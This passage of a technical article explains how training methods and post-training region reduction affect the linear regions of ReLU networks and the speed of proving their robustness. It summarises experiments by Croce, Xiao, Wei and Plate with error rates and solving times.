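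A larger input set need not be harder to verify either. Ladner and colleagues report results for a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier trained once to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 and once for changes of up to 8/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of 10,000 test images at 2/255 but only 134 at 8/255. The second network is less accurate, and misclassified images need no proof, but timeouts still fall from 7.9% to 2.3% of correctly classified images. Training for larger changes probably produced a network with tighter bounds. Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but barely changed them at 8/255, so width does not reliably predict difficulty.

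Bound propagation also takes little enough compute to try before choosing a method. SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the competition's main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and for those 544 the number of regions did not matter. For the rest, the gap between the first bound and the required limit gives some idea of how much splitting will be needed, though Ladner and colleagues do not report how closely this gap correlates with solving time.

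## Can a network be trained to have fewer regions to verify?

Training can move region boundaries away from the data. On handwritten digits, this has made exact verification more than 50 times as fast while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Accuracy drops more on photographs. Having fewer regions explains only part of the speed-up, because tighter bounds also help. In one comparison, the networks with the most regions were the fastest to verify.

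*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* describes how the boundaries between linear regions can also become sparser around the data late in ordinary training. The methods below are designed to produce this effect directly.

### Pushing boundaries away from the data

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, add a term to the training loss that enlarges the region around each training example x. It depends on two distances:

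- d_B is the distance from x to the nearest boundary of its region.
- d_D is the distance at which the region's affine function would change the predicted class.

Let d_B be the distance from an input to the boundary of its linear region, and d_D the distance to the decision boundary of that region's affine function. As in Singla and Feizi's method, a change smaller than both distances cannot alter the prediction, because the input stays in its region and the affine function keeps the same class. If d_D is smaller than d_B, the affine function changes class inside the region, where it is identical to the network, so d_D is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

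The added term is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. With a target of 0.15 and a boundary 0.05 away, the first part is 2/3, and it reaches zero once the boundary is 0.15 away. For a misclassified example, d_D counts as negative, so the second part is always positive. In practice, Croce and colleagues average over several of the nearest boundaries, so that each training step moves more of them.

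In a network with one hidden layer, the total number of regions is the same for almost all weights, so the term can only move boundaries away from the data. This is enough to reduce the number of regions that intersect a small set around an image.

The table gives results for a small convolutional network. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker could make it misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST or 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The lower end of each range comes from successful attacks, and the upper end from images not proven robust.

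| Training | MNIST error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0–100% | 24.63% | 91.0–100% |
| Adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0–100% | 27.04% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Larger regions | 1.65% | 6.0% | 34.61% | 57.5–61.0% |
| Larger regions and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 35.38% | 47.9–54.2% |

Adversarial training alone produced an MNIST network that resisted most attacks, but the verifiers could not prove it robust on any image. Adding the region term closed the gap between the share of images that resisted attack and the share proved robust. It also raised the error on unattacked images by 0.37 percentage points on MNIST and by about 8 on CIFAR-10.

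Croce and colleagues also timed a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on the ordinary network, which means it reached the limit on nearly every image. It took 35 to 79 minutes on networks trained with the region term, and reached an answer for at least 99.3% of the images. The largest speed-up was 51-fold, and would probably have been greater without the time limit.

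A further experiment left out the first part of the term, so training pushed away only the decision boundary. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the smallest successful attack averaged 1.69 in size with or without that part, but the average distance a verifier could guarantee was only 0.35 without it, compared with 0.69 with the full term. Moving the region boundaries as well therefore made robustness easier to prove without making attacks harder.

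In larger networks, the guarantee from a single region rarely equals the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. It did for 12,596 of 12,630 test images with a traffic-sign classifier that had one hidden layer, but for at most 0.09% of images with the convolutional networks.

### Keeping neurons stable

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalise unstable neurons instead. Over all allowed changes to an image, a neuron's weighted sum ranges from some lower value l to some upper value u. The penalty for the neuron is

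−tanh(1 + l × u).

The product l × u is negative if the neuron is unstable and positive if it is stable. A range from −2 to 2 gives a penalty of almost 1, a range from −1 to 1 gives 0, and a range from 1 to 2 gives almost −1.

Finding the exact range of every neuron would take too long during training, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which treats a neuron's inputs as varying independently and combines their extreme values. The estimated range can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron and some stable ones.

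The experiments started from adversarial training and added one technique at a time. An ℓ1 penalty (on the sum of the weights' absolute values) pushes many weights towards zero, and pruning then removes the smallest ones. Neuron pruning replaces neurons that are almost always on or almost always off. The results are for MNIST with pixel changes of up to 0.1.

| Training, with each step added to the last | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Average solving time |
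|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| ℓ1 penalty | 505 | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22.0 s |
| Pruning small weights | 503 | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Pruning neurons | 278 | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image, and the other rows cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes per image.

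The stability penalty made solving 13 times as fast and lowered accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. In a separate comparison, training with a stronger penalty left 84% fewer unstable neurons than training without one, made solving 65 times as fast, and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

Pruning small weights nearly halved the solving time without noticeably changing the number of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues attribute such gains to smaller linear programs, since a zero weight removes a term. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully predict solving time in other cases either. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 0.3 also had about 101 unstable neurons, but took 2.8 seconds per image instead of 0.5.

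With 101 unstable neurons, the set of allowed images could intersect up to 2¹⁰¹ (about 2.5 × 10³⁰) regions. The true number may be far lower, but solving takes half a second, which suggests that bounds rule out most combinations of neuron states without a search.

On CIFAR-10, training for stability lowers accuracy much more. For pixel changes of up to 8/255, the penalty cut the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.1% to 20.3%, but test accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. The true robust accuracy was between 7.1% and 31.3% before the penalty and between 20.3% and 22.7% after it, so the network may have become less robust even though more images were proved robust.

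Robust training tends to make neurons stable even without a special penalty. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares networks from several robust training methods and finds that, in every network, a large fraction of neurons is provably stable. In one network, the number of neurons that were not provably stable rose abruptly once the allowed pixel changes exceeded 0.1, the size used in training. Neurons that are stable at one size of change may therefore not be stable at larger ones.

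### Moving boundaries towards the data

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, do the opposite of Croce and colleagues. They pull region boundaries towards the data early in training, so that the network has more linear pieces where it has to fit the data. For each layer, they penalize the length of the vector of its neurons' weighted sums, divided by the number of neurons. The penalty is strongest in the early layers and shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training.

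A small weighted sum z(x) usually means that the neuron's boundary is close to x. Wei and colleagues prove that a boundary that crosses a given neighbourhood of x adds at least one region there, except in degenerate cases. But the distance to the boundary is |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖, so a network can also lower the penalty by shrinking a neuron's weights and bias together, which leaves the boundary in place. Wei and colleagues measured the distances on a two-dimensional dataset and found that boundaries did move closer.

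On small two-dimensional datasets, networks trained with the penalty had more regions, by exact count, than networks trained without it. They also learned faster and had higher test accuracy for most of training. On ImageNet, accuracy was higher with the penalty in the early epochs for all four architectures tested, but only about equal or slightly higher by the end. Final accuracy was worse when the penalty stayed at full strength throughout training.

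The ImageNet results are weak evidence that extra regions help. Wei and colleagues could not count regions in networks of that size. One of the four networks, a vision transformer, has smooth activation functions and therefore no exact linear regions, yet it benefited in the same way. The gain may therefore come from smaller weighted sums rather than from extra regions.

Wei and colleagues do not report verification times. More boundaries near an image mean more unstable neurons, so proofs would probably be slower unless the boundaries move away again as the penalty fades.

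### Removing regions after training

Plate and colleagues reduce the number of regions in a network that someone has already trained. Their aim is to speed up optimisation problems that contain the network, using the same kind of mixed-integer program as exact verifiers. They run a large sample of inputs through the network and then take three steps:

1. They lower the bias of each neuron that is on for at most 10% of the sample until it is always off, and delete it.
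2. They merge neurons in the same layer if their outputs are almost proportional, apart from a constant, and their on/off states rarely differ.
3. They raise the bias of each neuron that is on for at least 90% of the sample until it is always on.

The method leaves a neuron alone if changing it would shift its bias by more than 30% of the range of its weighted sum. It also adjusts the next layer's biases to cancel the average error.

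For example, the neuron max(0, x − 0.9) is on for 10% of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Replacing it with its average output, 0.005, removes a breakpoint and causes an error of at most 0.095, at x = 1. In a small random network with two inputs, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44, while the output stayed very close to the original.

The main test was to plan the production of sustainable aviation fuel at the lowest cost in 14 scenarios, with three networks representing chemical processes. For networks trained with an ℓ1 penalty, region reduction cut solving time by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two, and the optimal costs were typically within 1% of the reference. But two problems became infeasible, probably because one network's outputs are fractions that must add up to one, and small errors made their sum too high.

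The gains were larger for deep networks trained without the ℓ1 penalty. Plate and colleagues trained five networks with eight layers of 30 neurons to model biomass gasification. The solver could not finish any of the original problems in two hours, but it solved all five reduced ones in about two and a half minutes each, including reduction time.

The method changes the function, so a proof about the reduced network does not cover the original. Someone would have to use the reduced network in practice or bound the difference between the two networks. Plate and colleagues implement the third step by fixing the neuron's binary variable to "on", which excludes any input outside the sample at which the neuron would still be off. A verifier would have to check those inputs separately, since one of them could be a counterexample.

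### How many regions are redundant?

When an input crosses the boundary between two regions, one neuron switches and the gradient of the output changes by s∇z, where z is the neuron's weighted sum and s measures how strongly the output depends on that neuron. If this change is small, the two regions have almost the same affine function, and merging them loses little accuracy. Gamba and colleagues found many such regions in trained networks.

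Plate and colleagues tested how many regions a network needs by fitting a standard test function with two inputs and several peaks. The original networks had five layers of 25 neurons. For comparison with region reduction, they also made networks with 20% fewer neurons by pruning and by distillation. Pruning removed the neurons with the smallest weights and briefly retrained the rest, while distillation trained a new network from scratch to imitate the original. The table gives averages over five networks. R² measures the quality of the fit (1 is perfect), and the times are for finding the network's minimum.

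| Network | Regions | R² | Time, default bounds | Time, tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without ℓ1 penalty** | | | | |
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 146.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 49.3 s | 20.3 s |
| Pruned | 5,154 | 0.8642 | 31.7 s | 10.0 s |
| Distilled | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 20.6 s | 5.9 s |
| **With ℓ1 penalty** | | | | |
| Original | 8,560 | 0.9998 | 10.2 s | 3.3 s |
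| Region-reduced | 7,045 | 0.9859 | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Pruned | 4,232 | 0.8748 | 24.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Distilled | 5,422 | 0.9995 | 20.0 s | 4.1 s |

The distilled networks had about 36% fewer regions than the originals and fitted almost as well, so at least a third of the original regions were unnecessary for accuracy. Pruned networks with a similar number of regions fitted far worse. Accuracy therefore depends on where the remaining regions are, and finding a good arrangement takes time. Distillation took 13 to 26 minutes, while region reduction took less than three seconds.

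These results concern a smooth function of two variables. The drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggest that image classifiers can lose fewer regions near the data without becoming less accurate, although the training methods of Croce et al. and Xiao et al. restrict more than the number of regions.

### Fewer regions or tighter bounds?

In the table, the two kinds of network with the most regions had the shortest solving times, whichever bounds the solver used. The ℓ1 penalty raised the number of regions by 27% but made solving 14 times as fast. Pruning the networks trained with this penalty then halved the number of regions and more than doubled the solving time.

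Plate and colleagues computed tighter bounds by solving two linear programs for each neuron, which leaves the network and its regions unchanged. For the original networks without the ℓ1 penalty, these bounds alone reduced the time from 146.5 to 49.3 seconds, exactly as much as region reduction did with the default bounds.

Region reduction still made solving more than twice as fast when both networks had tighter bounds. But it also deletes neurons and fixes binary variables, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fewer regions. For the chemical processes, Plate and colleagues did not count regions.

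Interval arithmetic explains the ℓ1 result. If every input to a neuron has a range of width r, the computed range of its weighted sum has width r × Σ|w|, where Σ|w| is the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. Five layers can widen the range by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 if that sum is 3 for every neuron, but by a factor of less than 8 if it is 1.5. The ℓ1 penalty reduces these sums, and the narrower ranges give the solver tighter relaxations even if the number of regions rises.

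In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) compared how training options affect regions, stable neurons and solving time. They found that the ℓ1 penalty narrowed the neurons' ranges and made more neurons stable. Dropout, which encourages redundancy among neurons, made some problems harder to solve. They describe a trade-off between this redundancy, which is often desirable, and the difficulty of optimising over the network.

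### Certified training since 2018

The solving times from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest, because Xiao and colleagues ran a general-purpose solver on eight CPU cores, while the leading verifiers now compute bounds on GPUs.

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over all allowed changes to an example and adjusts the weights to lower that bound, without counting regions or unstable neurons. This approach was already competitive in 2018. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, the best bound-based method certified 35.2% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of about 8/255, while training with the stability penalty allowed proofs for 20.3%.

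Plate and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Tsay that penalises either the width of the neurons' ranges or the gap between the relaxed problem and the exact one. Some developers also use the verifier during training, as both the α,β-CROWN team and Yarbrough and colleagues did for their stability proofs.
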